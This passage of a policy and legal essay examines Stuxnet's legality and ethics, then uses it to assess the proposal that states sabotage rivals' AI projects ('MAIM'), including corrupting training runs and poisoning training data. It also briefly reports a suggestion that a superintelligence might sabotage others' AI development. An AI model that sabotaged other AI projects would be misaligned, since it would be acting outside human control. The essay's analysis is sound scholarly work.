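This is a narrow reading, and Roscini acknowledges that other scholars disagree. The United States promised under the treaty not to help other countries get nuclear weapons, and it could argue that the whole bargain is pointless if members cheat. Israel can't make that argument because it has never joined the treaty. It might have a stronger argument based on the Security Council's orders, since all UN members are entitled to have those obeyed and Israel could say that Iran's defiance endangered it more than any other state. Roscini finds no specially affected state here, but he doesn't discuss this argument in detail.

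His argument about safeguards is weaker. He writes that the IAEA had never established non-compliance by Iran, but its Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in a September 2005 resolution. That finding still doesn't justify the sabotage. If the safeguards agreement is bilateral, between Iran and the agency, then the agency is the injured party, and it didn't ask anyone to destroy centrifuges.

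Some uninjured states may be able to act on behalf of others. The International Law Commission left open whether the "lawful measures" they may take include countermeasures. Roscini argues that once the UN Security Council has imposed mandatory sanctions, as it had on Iran, uninjured states may only carry out those sanctions.

Secrecy also makes it awkward for an injured state to follow the required steps of demand, notice and an offer to negotiate. Western governments had repeatedly demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and had negotiated with it, but neither sponsor gave notice of countermeasures. Roscini thinks a strict duty of notice is unrealistic for cyber operations, because a warned target can strengthen its defences. He points out that the notice need not describe the measure or its timing, so a government could announce a response and keep the method secret. This is a sensible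 compromise, although the government would lose some deniability.

Stuxnet is also hard to reconcile with the duty to choose reversible countermeasures, because the damage to the rotors was permanent. That duty is not absolute, and flooding a network with traffic, which is easier to undo, can't reach a plant with no internet connection. The worm did satisfy the related condition that a countermeasure be aimed at the wrongdoer, because its checks on hardware kept it from damaging other countries' machinery.

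The countermeasures defence still fails if the worm broke centrifuges, because countermeasures may not involve force. A minority of lawyers would allow limited forcible countermeasures, but they have in mind a response to force, and Iran's alleged wrong was enriching uranium. The defence could work only if the worm had done no physical damage, in which case the sabotage would have failed.

### What the Security Council had ordered

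The Security Council could have authorised the sabotage. It can act once it finds a threat to peace, without finding that a state has broken the law. Article 42 of the Charter provides for action by "air, sea, or land forces", but Roscini argues that the drafters meant to cover every military domain they knew of, and that the provision can extend to cyberspace.

The Security Council did not authorise force against Iran. In July 2006 it demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. That December it adopted sanctions under Article 41, not Article 42, requiring states to block trade in sensitive nuclear equipment and freeze the assets of people and companies involved in the programme. It widened the sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010. None of the resolutions mentions cyber operations or contains the phrase "all necessary means", which the Council normally uses to authorise force. Russia, Tanzania, Argentina,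 Nigeria and Mexico said in the debates that the resolutions did not permit force. The Council adopted the 2010 resolution on 9 June, eight days before Ulasen identified the worm.

A state might argue that it can enforce the Council's demands without new authorisation, and the United States made a similar claim about Iraq in 2003. An article in Just Security recalls that the official justification for the invasion was Iraq's material breach of a ceasefire resolution, not preventive self-defence. Many governments rejected this argument, but the Council had at least authorised force against Iraq in 1990. It had never authorised force against Iran, so there was no earlier permission to revive. Only the Council and its sanctions committee could extend the sanctions, which also makes it hard for individual states to claim that they were merely completing the Council's work.

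### The lesser evil

Stuxnet was probably unlawful, but that doesn't settle whether it was wrong. Its defenders can point out that it broke machines without the deaths that bombing would have caused. Iran's government counted 1,060 dead in the twelve-day war of June 2025, and Israel lost more than 30 people. Zee News' *Is the war launched by the United States and Israel against Iran* cites Iranian Red Crescent figures of more than 780 deaths in Iran in the first days of the 2026 war, including 165 girls and staff at a school in Minab.

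If the choice in 2008 was between a worm and a war like these, the worm was far better. But if Bush and Obama would not have bombed Iran even without the worm, the alternative was sanctions and negotiation, and the sabotage introduced force into a dispute in which the United States was not yet using any. Since the Bush administration's reviews had advised against air strikes, the lesser-evil argument depends mostly on whether Israel would have attacked, and nobody can be sure of that. The worm was also part of a campaign in which several Iranian nuclear scientists were killed, so its defenders have to justify more than a bloodless operation.

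Philosophers have asked whether operations like Stuxnet need their own moral rules. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped much modern thinking about the ethics of war, later suggested that no-fly zones and limited strikes belong to a category of force short of war, which he called *jus ad vim*. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun developed the idea in 2013. They argued that a government considering limited force should not have to exhaust every alternative, as it would before a war, but should have to show that the act is unlikely to escalate into one.

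Stuxnet meets these standards fairly well, since its aim was narrow, it was discriminating and it didn't lead directly to war. The philosopher Helen Frowe has objected that separate rules are unnecessary, because the ordinary principles of necessity and proportionality already demand less justification for smaller harms. The two approaches give much the same result in this case. Both require a wrong serious enough to justify damaging another country's property, so both depend on what Iran intended, which is uncertain.

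Small errors in estimating the risks can change whether sabotage would save lives on average, which weakens the argument some people would make that uncertainty is the reason to act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was an even chance that Iran would build a bomb, that an Iranian bomb would bring a one per cent risk of nuclear war each year, and that such a war would kill a million people. A three-month delay would then save 1,250 lives on average, without killing anyone. But if the sabotage also made Iran slightly more determined, raising the chance of a bomb from 50 to 51 per cent, it would cause about 1,800 deaths on average over twenty years, more than the delay prevented. The calculation gives no reliable answer because nobody knows the figures to within one percentage point, or anything close to it.

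Any frightened government can make the same argument for prevention. Iran could argue that Israel is hostile, has nuclear weapons and has not joined the NPT, and that code that secretly wrecked the Dimona reactor would make Iranians safer. A supporter of Stuxnet who would condemn that operation has to explain the difference. Israel's defenders would point to Iran's threats and its support for armed groups. That response has some merit, but Iran would not accept their judgment, and no neutral body would settle the dispute.

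Another objection is that governments will use force more often when it involves little risk, scrutiny or expense. Leaders who order an air strike risk losing pilots, face questions from their legislatures and have to explain themselves to other governments. A secret program on a memory stick avoids most of this. Stuxnet was expensive to develop, but it was cheaper than a war, and for two years no government had to defend it publicly. Governments may also examine their reasons less carefully if they never have to give them.

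Events since 2010 only modestly support this worry. No other state is known to have secretly worn out a rival's machinery in the same way, perhaps because it is so difficult. But saboteurs did return to Natanz, where an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building in July 2020, nine months before the bomb that cut the plant's power. Sabotage against Iran became almost routine, although the use of code to carry it out did not.

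### Osirak, Syria and Iran

Governments have also used open force to try to stop nuclear programmes, and other states' reactions give some idea of how they would have responded to a public defence of Stuxnet.

| Attack | Justification offered | Reaction | Delay achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, June 1981 | Self-defence, before the reactor started up | The Security Council condemned it unanimously | Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but expanded a secret programme |
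| Reactor at al-Kibar, Syria, September 2007 | None at the time | Very little | Syria never rebuilt it |
| Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Self-defence by Israel; collective self-defence by the United States | Condemnation from the Non-Aligned Movement, support for Israel from the G7 | American estimates ranged from a few months to two years |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Self-defence, then a continuing armed conflict | The UN secretary-general condemned the fighting; several Gulf states later joined the American side | Unclear while the conflict continues |

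Israel defended its attack on Osirak with an early form of the last window test. It said that Iraq's French-built reactor would soon contain radioactive fuel, and that bombing it after that would spread fallout over Baghdad. The Security Council was not persuaded, and even the United States voted to condemn the attack. The US ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Iran had weak grounds to object because its own aircraft had bombed the same site the previous September.

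The raid on Osirak destroyed the reactor but may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was badly suited to making weapons material and that Iraq's nuclear effort had lacked direction. After the attack, Saddam Hussein gave much firmer support to a secret uranium enrichment programme. Others reply that Iraq would have found some military use for the reactor. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

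The Syrian case is closest to Stuxnet in how governments handled it. Roscini notes that Israel used a cyberattack to neutralise radars and anti-aircraft batteries before the raid. Israel said nothing about the raid afterwards and didn't formally acknowledge it until 2018. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace but denied that it had lost a reactor, and few other governments objected. This counts against Fidler's theory that the silence after Stuxnet reflected a more lenient standard for code, because Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor with ordinary bombs and met almost the same silence. Deniability and the target's embarrassment explain both cases better.

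By 2025 governments were giving their reasons in public again. Israel said that Iran was close to a bomb and that it had to act before it was too late. After the American strikes of 22 June, Washington told the UN Security Council that it had used force in collective self-defence of Israel. The article in Just Security argues that this claim is unconvincing, and quotes the traditional view that a state's military capacity to destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis" for defensive force. Lawyers were divided, and JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, cites one essay that calls Israel's attack fully justified and another, by Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, on whether it began a new war or was part of an existing one.

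In a letter of 10 March 2026, which Lawfare quotes, the United States described the new attacks as "necessary and proportionate actions" under Article 51 and said that it was also defending Israel. In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, argues that the letter does not identify a legal basis for the attack. Supporters answered that the critics were taking too narrow a view. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) cites the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which says that customary law has always allowed a response to imminent attacks. That view is widely held, but supporters still have to show that an Iranian attack was imminent.

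The South African lawyer Chris Gevers says in Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026) that dangerous capabilities are not enough to justify self-defence. If they were, he argues, states would "effectively decide for themselves" when the Charter applied to them. Mahmoud Patel, a professor at the University of the Western Cape, adds that Netanyahu's stated aim of regime change makes it harder to call the war on Iran proportionate. Stuxnet does not raise this problem because wearing out centrifuges was very unlikely to overthrow a government.

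These cases suggest that a public claim of self-defence for Stuxnet would have met considerable disagreement. The Council clearly rejected preventive force when it condemned the Osirak raid. Later reactions are more divided, partly because of states' attitudes to Iran. But repeated attacks do not make prevention lawful, particularly when the attackers themselves describe them as responses to an imminent or continuing attack.

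### Did sabotage replace war or postpone it?

Stuxnet did not replace war in the long run, since Israel and the United States eventually bombed Natanz. It is harder to say whether it postponed the war. The strikes of June 2025 came about fifteen years after the worm's discovery, but the worm set enrichment back by only weeks or months. The 2015 nuclear agreement is a much more likely reason for most of the wait. It gave Israel's allies a strong argument against an attack, and it kept Iran's stockpile low until after Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

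The sabotage could still have mattered early on. If it persuaded Israel to hold off attacking in 2008 or 2009, it left time for the sanctions and negotiations that led to the agreement. Any such effect had ended by 2012, when Israeli leaders were again threatening to attack.

Later sabotage may have sped up the programme it was meant to slow. Within days of the explosion at Natanz in April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, though it might well have done so anyway once the 2015 agreement had broken down. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level, and Netanyahu cited Iran's highly enriched uranium as a reason for Israel's attack.

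Bombing has not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear program either. Inspectors lost track of much of the highly enriched uranium after the strikes of June 2025. In April 2026, more than a month into the next war, Trump said he didn't care about the uranium because it was underground. Fighting resumed in July after an interim agreement collapsed.

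## Stuxnet as a precedent for disrupting a rival's AI project

Some writers on artificial intelligence have taken the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as a model. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicted that great powers would sabotage one another's most advanced AI projects. They thought the threat of sabotage could keep any of these powers from racing ahead, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return.

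### The proposal

The three were worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A state with sole control of it might invent weapons its rivals could not counter, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument and reply to its critics. They think the clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

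In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the most advanced AI development, describes how a government could respond to a rival's dangerous AI project. The government would learn about the project through espionage. It might then secretly degrade the project's training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. If that failed, it could attack the computers openly, strike the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

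Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to restrain governments, which have little reason to pay for a project they expect others to disable before it is finished. The threat would also give states leverage to demand inspections. To keep the arrangement stable, they wanted governments to tell one another what they would not tolerate, build data centres far from cities, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals became alarmed.

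Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage preemption. Under the definitions applied to Iran, it would usually count as prevention, because training a model is not an attack and the saboteur fears what the rival might do with the model later. They would answer that a rival close to superintelligence is already an imminent threat to other states' survival.

### How Iran entered the debate

Much of the criticism of MAIM compares it with nuclear deterrence. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists the conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough weapons survive to strike back. Wildeford and Delaney find most of these conditions missing or doubtful in AI.

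Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. They say MAIM depends on disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who did it. They compare it to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They wrote this in September 2025, three months after American aircraft bombed Iran, so their precedent seems to be the whole campaign and not just Stuxnet. But if nuclear deterrence is the wrong comparison, their argument depends more on the Iranian precedent.

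*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda, lists the cyberattacks on Iran alongside Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime bomb project and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme. Iran is the best peacetime example of the three, because Germany was at war with the saboteurs and the North Korean case is much less well established.

Abecassis draws the opposite lesson from Stuxnet. He points out that it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and expects sabotage of AI hardware to be similarly incomplete.

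The Stuxnet analogy is useful to a government only if that government can detect a rival's AI project in time, reach it secretly, delay it long enough to matter, avoid serious escalation, and repeat the sabotage when the rival recovers. The evidence from Natanz supports some of these premises much better than others.

### Seeing the project in time

Iran's opponents could observe Natanz unusually well. They knew about the plant more than three years before Iran restarted enrichment, and the inspectors' reports later let them estimate roughly how far Iran was from a bomb. Even so, Iran began building Fordow in secret, and American intelligence could not be sure what Iran's leaders intended.

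The largest AI data centres are also hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja note that they are too big and produce too much heat to put underground easily. But it is harder to discover what the computers inside are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, because developers can also advance through better algorithms or more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models.

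Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that a country may have a dozen laboratories to watch. Spying can itself cause a crisis, since an agent who gets in to monitor a project may also steal from it. He describes two dangerous mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might not notice a powerful new model design until it is too late.

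Abecassis adds that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can greatly improve a model after its main training run. A state could also automate its AI research gradually, giving its rivals no obvious moment to act. He also finds the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but a government needs information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

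Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to intervene. They say poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That may be true, but it doesn't help a government choose the right target.

They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a good example in their favour. Russia doesn't know exactly which aerial incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, yet the uncertainty still restrains it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that talks and early, mild sabotage could make the limits clearer. But the sabotage would have to be visible to do this, since Iran learned nothing about anyone's limits while it blamed its own engineers.

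### Getting in and staying hidden

Someone had to carry Stuxnet into a guarded plant with no internet connection, but an AI company would probably be easier to infiltrate. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in 2025 that security at most laboratories was "remarkably lax", and Arnold said the same of Western firms. The supply chains for the best AI chips are also fragile, so a state might be able to slow a project without infiltrating it.

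Sabotage of an AI project could be harder to hide than it was at Natanz, where Iran's IR-1 centrifuges broke so often that a few more failures looked normal. Abecassis writes that AI developers measure a model's performance closely throughout its main training run, so they might well notice interference before the run was finished. They could then return to an earlier saved copy of the model. The rival state would lose some computing time but not have to replace wrecked machinery.

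Stuxnet's developers also had years to study an obsolete machine, and could practise on the centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. A saboteur targeting an AI project could rehearse on similar chips, which are easier to obtain than centrifuges, but would have to keep up with software that the project's developers can change in days.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect important AI projects to become better protected, perhaps with AI systems that find and fix weaknesses. If secret sabotage stopped working, a government that wanted to keep threatening a rival's project would have to rely on missile strikes.

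MAIM's supporters would try to prevent this by leaving AI projects somewhat exposed. Barnett and Scher say that security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. Very few levels of security would meet both conditions. Iran never agreed to remain vulnerable, and it put its second enrichment plant inside a mountain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fortifying a project takes time and money that its owner could have spent on research. But a government that expects superintelligence to decide its survival would probably fortify its project anyway.

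### Would three months be enough?

Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's enrichment by weeks to a few months. That mattered little to a nuclear programme that was years from a weapon, but a similar delay could matter a lot in AI, where the leaders may be only months apart. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the frontier. Many leading Chinese developers release their models this way, so the figure is a rough guide to China's position. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States.

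Suppose the leading country loses all progress for a time while its rival carries on at the same speed.

| Time the leader loses | If the rival was four months behind | If the rival was six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | Leader still just over three months ahead | Leader still just over five months ahead |
| Three months | Leader one month ahead | Leader three months ahead |
| One year | Rival eight months ahead | Rival six months ahead |

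A delay no longer than the one at Natanz could therefore remove most of a four-month lead. But Iran did nearly all its enrichment in one plant, while Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models. If sabotage delayed the leading laboratory by three months and the next was one month behind it, the United States would lose only one month. A rival that had been four months behind would still be three months behind. A saboteur would have to disrupt every laboratory near the front to delay the whole country by three months.

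The published lag may also understate the real lead, since companies can use stronger models internally before they release them. A rival that learns from the leader's products and research might slow down when the leader does.

A recursion would make each month more valuable. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on possibly doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a three-month delay would hold back two and a half years of research at the old pace. This is the best argument that even brief sabotage could matter, although the saboteur would have to act quickly enough to use the delay.

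A one-year delay causes a different problem. It puts the saboteur ahead, which gives the victim the same reason to attack the saboteur's project. This problem did not arise at Natanz because the United States and Israel were trying to stop Iran from getting a bomb, not racing it to build one. If the two AI powers each lost three months, the gap between them would still be four months.

Abecassis has seen something similar in tabletop exercises, in which participants play the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other secretly, and both slowed down, but neither stopped. He admits that the sample is limited, but concludes that sabotage is likely to delay a project without preventing it. He doubts that a delay would deter a government that expects either to dominate the world or to be dominated.

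Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. The losses are not quite equal, because stopping early saves money. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs 1 and success is worth 100. A government that considers only the average outcome will continue unless sabotage cuts its chance of success below one per cent. Abecassis notes that leaders are often more cautious than that, which helps MAIM, though fear of a rival could make them less cautious.

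Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival continues its AI project. Threats could steer the rival towards less dangerous research, and it would have to spend part of its budget on defence. If it fortified the project despite repeated warnings, other states would have better evidence of its intentions and could consider stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any government would continue at all costs. Their reply makes a reasonable case that sabotage could slow a rival, but a weaker case that the threat alone would produce restraint.

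Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to slow AI development without stopping it permanently. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and developers might eventually no longer need the huge data centres that are easiest to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise hope only to delay dangerous projects for some years while states agree on better ways to check one another.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the chain, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but his six-month threshold is a useful comparison for Stuxnet, which caused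 a shorter delay according to the best-supported estimate.

A rival that is only a little behind may also prefer copying the leader to sabotaging it. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal an American model and stay competitive that way. In a comment under their article, a defender of the proposal suggested that theft might count as a mild form of MAIM because it narrows the gap. But theft would not reduce the danger that someone loses control of a superintelligence, since it leaves more states able to build one.

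### Would a nuclear power hold back?

Iran did not openly retaliate for Stuxnet, and its later attacks on American banks came through groups with invented names. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and the United States did, so Iran had strong reasons to avoid a war. The United States and China can each destroy much of the other, so neither would be too weak to retaliate for sabotage.

The largest difference between Natanz and an American or Chinese AI project is that the victim could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that this could deter the saboteur. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney adds that AI computing is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces,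 so a victim might see an attack on it as more serious than the attacker intended.

Hendrycks and Khoja support MAIM by citing the same kind of threat as evidence that a vague threat can deter. They say American generals have warned of a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that no rival seems eager to find out how severe is enough. The example also shows how hard MAIM might be to carry out, since such a threat deters the government considering sabotage.

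Nuclear weapons would restrain the victim as well. Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down at 60 per cent, largely on the view that its public would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning an AI race. Washington also kept quiet about the Soviet pilots in Korea, which shows that one nuclear power may conceal another's hostile acts. It might tolerate limited, deniable sabotage of an AI laboratory in the same way, although Korea was neither country's homeland.

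But limited sabotage is likely to cause only a limited delay. An attack that set a country's AI development back by a year would probably have to disable several laboratories or destroy data centres, which would be much harder to ignore. Iran's reactions are weak evidence of this, since Stuxnet confused it but the explosion of 2021 made it openly defiant. A saboteur facing a nuclear power may therefore have to choose between a safe attack and an effective one.

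Mistakes would make this worse. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side, fearing an imminent attack on its project, decides to attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced model there. They also point out that MAIM works only if leaders on both sides already know about it and believe in it.

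Hendrycks and Khoja think that rational states racing to superintelligence without cooperating would escalate anyway, and that agreed steps would make the conflict more orderly. When Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for dominance was the real aggression and that sabotage could be self-defence. Their reply does not settle whether international law would accept sabotage as self-defence.

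Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not decide whether MAIM or an uncontrolled race would be more likely to end in nuclear war. The evidence from Natanz can't settle the question either, because Stuxnet's target, Iran, had no nuclear weapons. Iran's restraint gives no good reason to expect the same of an American or Chinese government.

### Doing it again

Stuxnet was hard to repeat once Iran knew about it. The inspectors' counts show no second loss on the same scale.

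Barnett and Scher ask whether two AI powers would eventually run out of ways to sabotage each other as each repaired its weaknesses. In Iran's case, the attackers found new ways, but these were more violent, first explosives and then air strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja could say that this is how an escalation ladder is supposed to work, but the attackers could escalate against Iran without risking nuclear retaliation.

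### Fast16 and the sabotage of calculations

Fast16, malware whose oldest parts appear to date from about 2005, may be a closer technical precedent than Stuxnet. The security company SentinelOne published the first public analysis of it in April 2026. According to Symantec's *Fast16*, the malware spread between computers on a target network but was built not to leave it. It falsified the results of engineering software rather than interfering with machinery.

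The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) reports that fast16 interfered with two programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, that engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. It acted only during full-scale simulations of a detonation, and only when the simulated material became denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and reaches 30 only when an implosion compresses it, as in a nuclear weapon. Because fast16 spread through the network, an engineer who repeated the calculation on another machine would get the same false answer.

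The malware contained rules for as many as ten versions of the software. Its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec's researchers suggest that the victim noticed something odd and went back to the older version, and that the attackers then corrupted it too. If so, secret sabotage can continue for years against a target that keeps changing, as long as the victim blames the software.

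Nobody has established who made fast16 or how much it delayed anyone's work. Its name appears in a file that an anonymous group leaked in 2017 with tools attributed to the Equation Group, the team that Kaspersky had linked to Stuxnet. Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs* reports that analysts who had worked with Symantec on Stuxnet consider Iran a credible target.

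Fast16 resembles an attack on AI training more closely than Stuxnet does, because such an attack would also corrupt a long and expensive computation without breaking the computer. SentinelOne, quoted in Security Affairs' *Fast16*, called it a "harbinger" of attacks on very costly computing work of national importance. In *Import AI 457*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that a superintelligence might use similar methods to prevent others from being built. In MAIM the saboteur is a government rather than an AI system, but the victim would face much the same problem.

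Weapons designers rely on simulations partly because they can't set off a nuclear device every time they want to check an answer, so a false result may go unnoticed for a long time. AI developers, however, can test a model as soon as they have it. They would probably catch sabotage that made the model obviously worse, but they might miss a rarer or more subtle fault.

Delaney points out that an attacker might make a government afraid to use a model for military purposes by hiding a flaw in it, or merely claiming to have done so. Stuxnet's makers hoped to undermine Iranian engineers' confidence in a similar way. Making a claim alone takes almost no effort, so a rival may not believe it.

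### Open strikes on data centres

In 2026, attackers openly struck data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine during wars already under way. Those strikes resemble the later steps of MAIM more than they resemble Stuxnet. They also weaken Wildeford and Delaney's 2025 objection that people regard missile strikes on data centres as far beyond acceptable conduct, since some governments at war evidently don't.

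Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons to the strikes on its territory, but it was already fighting a large war, so another strike did not force it to decide whether to start one. A missile that hit an American or Chinese data centre in peacetime would force that decision. Damaging a data centre to hurt an enemy's war effort or economy is also a different task from stopping a research project that may have copies of its work elsewhere.

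Stuxnet is the best-documented precedent for secretly breaking a rival's equipment in peacetime, while fast16 is closer to corrupting an AI training run. The wider campaign against Iran better matches MAIM's progression from secret sabotage to bombing. None of these cases involved two nuclear powers that each left its own project open to the other's sabotage, which is the situation MAIM's supporters want to create.

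### Resilience or inspection

Some of the RAND critics would rather make sabotage less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that rivals restrain themselves, reassure one another and become harder to harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), argues that the United States should make its AI industry resilient, partly so that an attacker would gain less. This is nearly the opposite of leaving projects exposed to sabotage. It might prevent a war over one data centre, but a rival that feared American superintelligence would have fewer mild ways to slow its development.

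Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. States could monitor these more easily than a model's abilities, but drawing the line there would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Iran's experience partly supports him. Inspectors could count centrifuges, and the limits in the 2015 agreement set Iran's programme back far more than Stuxnet had. But Iran accepted those limits under heavy sanctions, and the United States later left the agreement. It is hard to see who could put the same pressure on the United States or China.

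## How the threshold would apply to sabotage of AI development

The Tallinn experts called Stuxnet a use of force because it broke centrifuges. Sabotaging an AI project might not require breaking any equipment, since the valuable product is a file and a long computation can go wrong while every processor keeps working. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes attacks both with and without physical damage in its proposal.

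In *“Attacking” Big Data*, the American lawyers Corn and Jensen (2023) considered a milder form of sabotage, in which the United States would corrupt the data that Chinese developers use to train AI. They concluded that carefully designed operations could hold China back without breaking international law. In a summary of their chapter, the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they say that they are not advocating such operations and that corrupting training data is unlikely to be a use of force.

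### Four cases in peacetime

The table applies the general rules to four hypothetical cases, assuming that a state is responsible and has no legal justification. Its answers are predictions, because no court has ruled on the sabotage of an AI project.

| Effect | Violation of sovereignty | Prohibited intervention | Use of force | Armed attack | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training run secretly fails, with no harm to hardware | Yes for France and the African Union, disputed elsewhere | Depends on the purpose | Probably not | No | Fairly sure about force, unsure about sovereignty |
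| A trained model's files disappear for good | The same, with a somewhat stronger case | Depends on the purpose | Probably not, but disputed | Very unlikely | Less sure about force |
| Processors or cooling equipment break | Yes, except on the British view | Yes, if it is force | Yes, unless the damage is minor | Probably not, unless the destruction is very large | Sure about force, unsure about armed attack |
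| A power cut also darkens a city | Probably | Depends on the purpose | Doubtful if it only causes inconvenience, likely if people die | Only if the consequences are grave | Unsure until the effects are known |

The answers on sovereignty vary because governments disagree about the rule itself. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) divides them into three camps. France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access to computer systems on a state's territory as a violation. Japan and most Western governments say a violation requires physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with an inherently governmental function, such as running elections. Britain doesn't accept that a separate rule on sovereignty exists yet, and the United States has avoided taking a position.

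Whether sabotage would be unlawful intervention is harder to predict because it depends on what the saboteur wants. A state is normally free to decide whether to build advanced AI, so the remaining question is whether the sabotage is coercive. Corn and Jensen think corrupting data may be coercive if the saboteur intends to dictate the other government's actions or deprive it of a protected choice. A training run that fails for no visible reason obstructs a government's policy but puts no pressure on a government that suspects nothing. The coercion is much clearer if the saboteur lets the rival know why its projects keep failing, in order to make it give up. Coercion counts even if the target refuses to give in, according to the Tallinn commentary quoted in CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*. Sabotage used as a deterrent is therefore more likely to be unlawful intervention than sabotage that only causes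 a delay.

### Whether lost data or lost function is damage

Whether the first two cases could be force depends on a dispute about what damage means.

On the narrowest view, only physical harm counts. The Charter's drafters refused to extend the ban beyond armed force, and its preamble also uses the term "armed force", as CCDCOE points out. Israel similarly holds that only tangible things can be objects under the law of armed conflict. On that approach, deleting a file would damage no object, however much the file cost to make.

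Others argue that a machine is damaged when it stops doing its job, even if no part is broken. When the second group of Tallinn experts defined attacks in wartime, most accepted lost function as damage only if restoring it would require replacing physical components. Some would also have included a system that needed its operating system or essential data reinstalled. Deleting a trained model would probably not meet the majority's condition, because the processors could start another job at once. It might meet the wider one, because the service stops until someone restores the files. A spoiled training run is a weaker case under either condition, because the processors worked throughout but computed the wrong thing.

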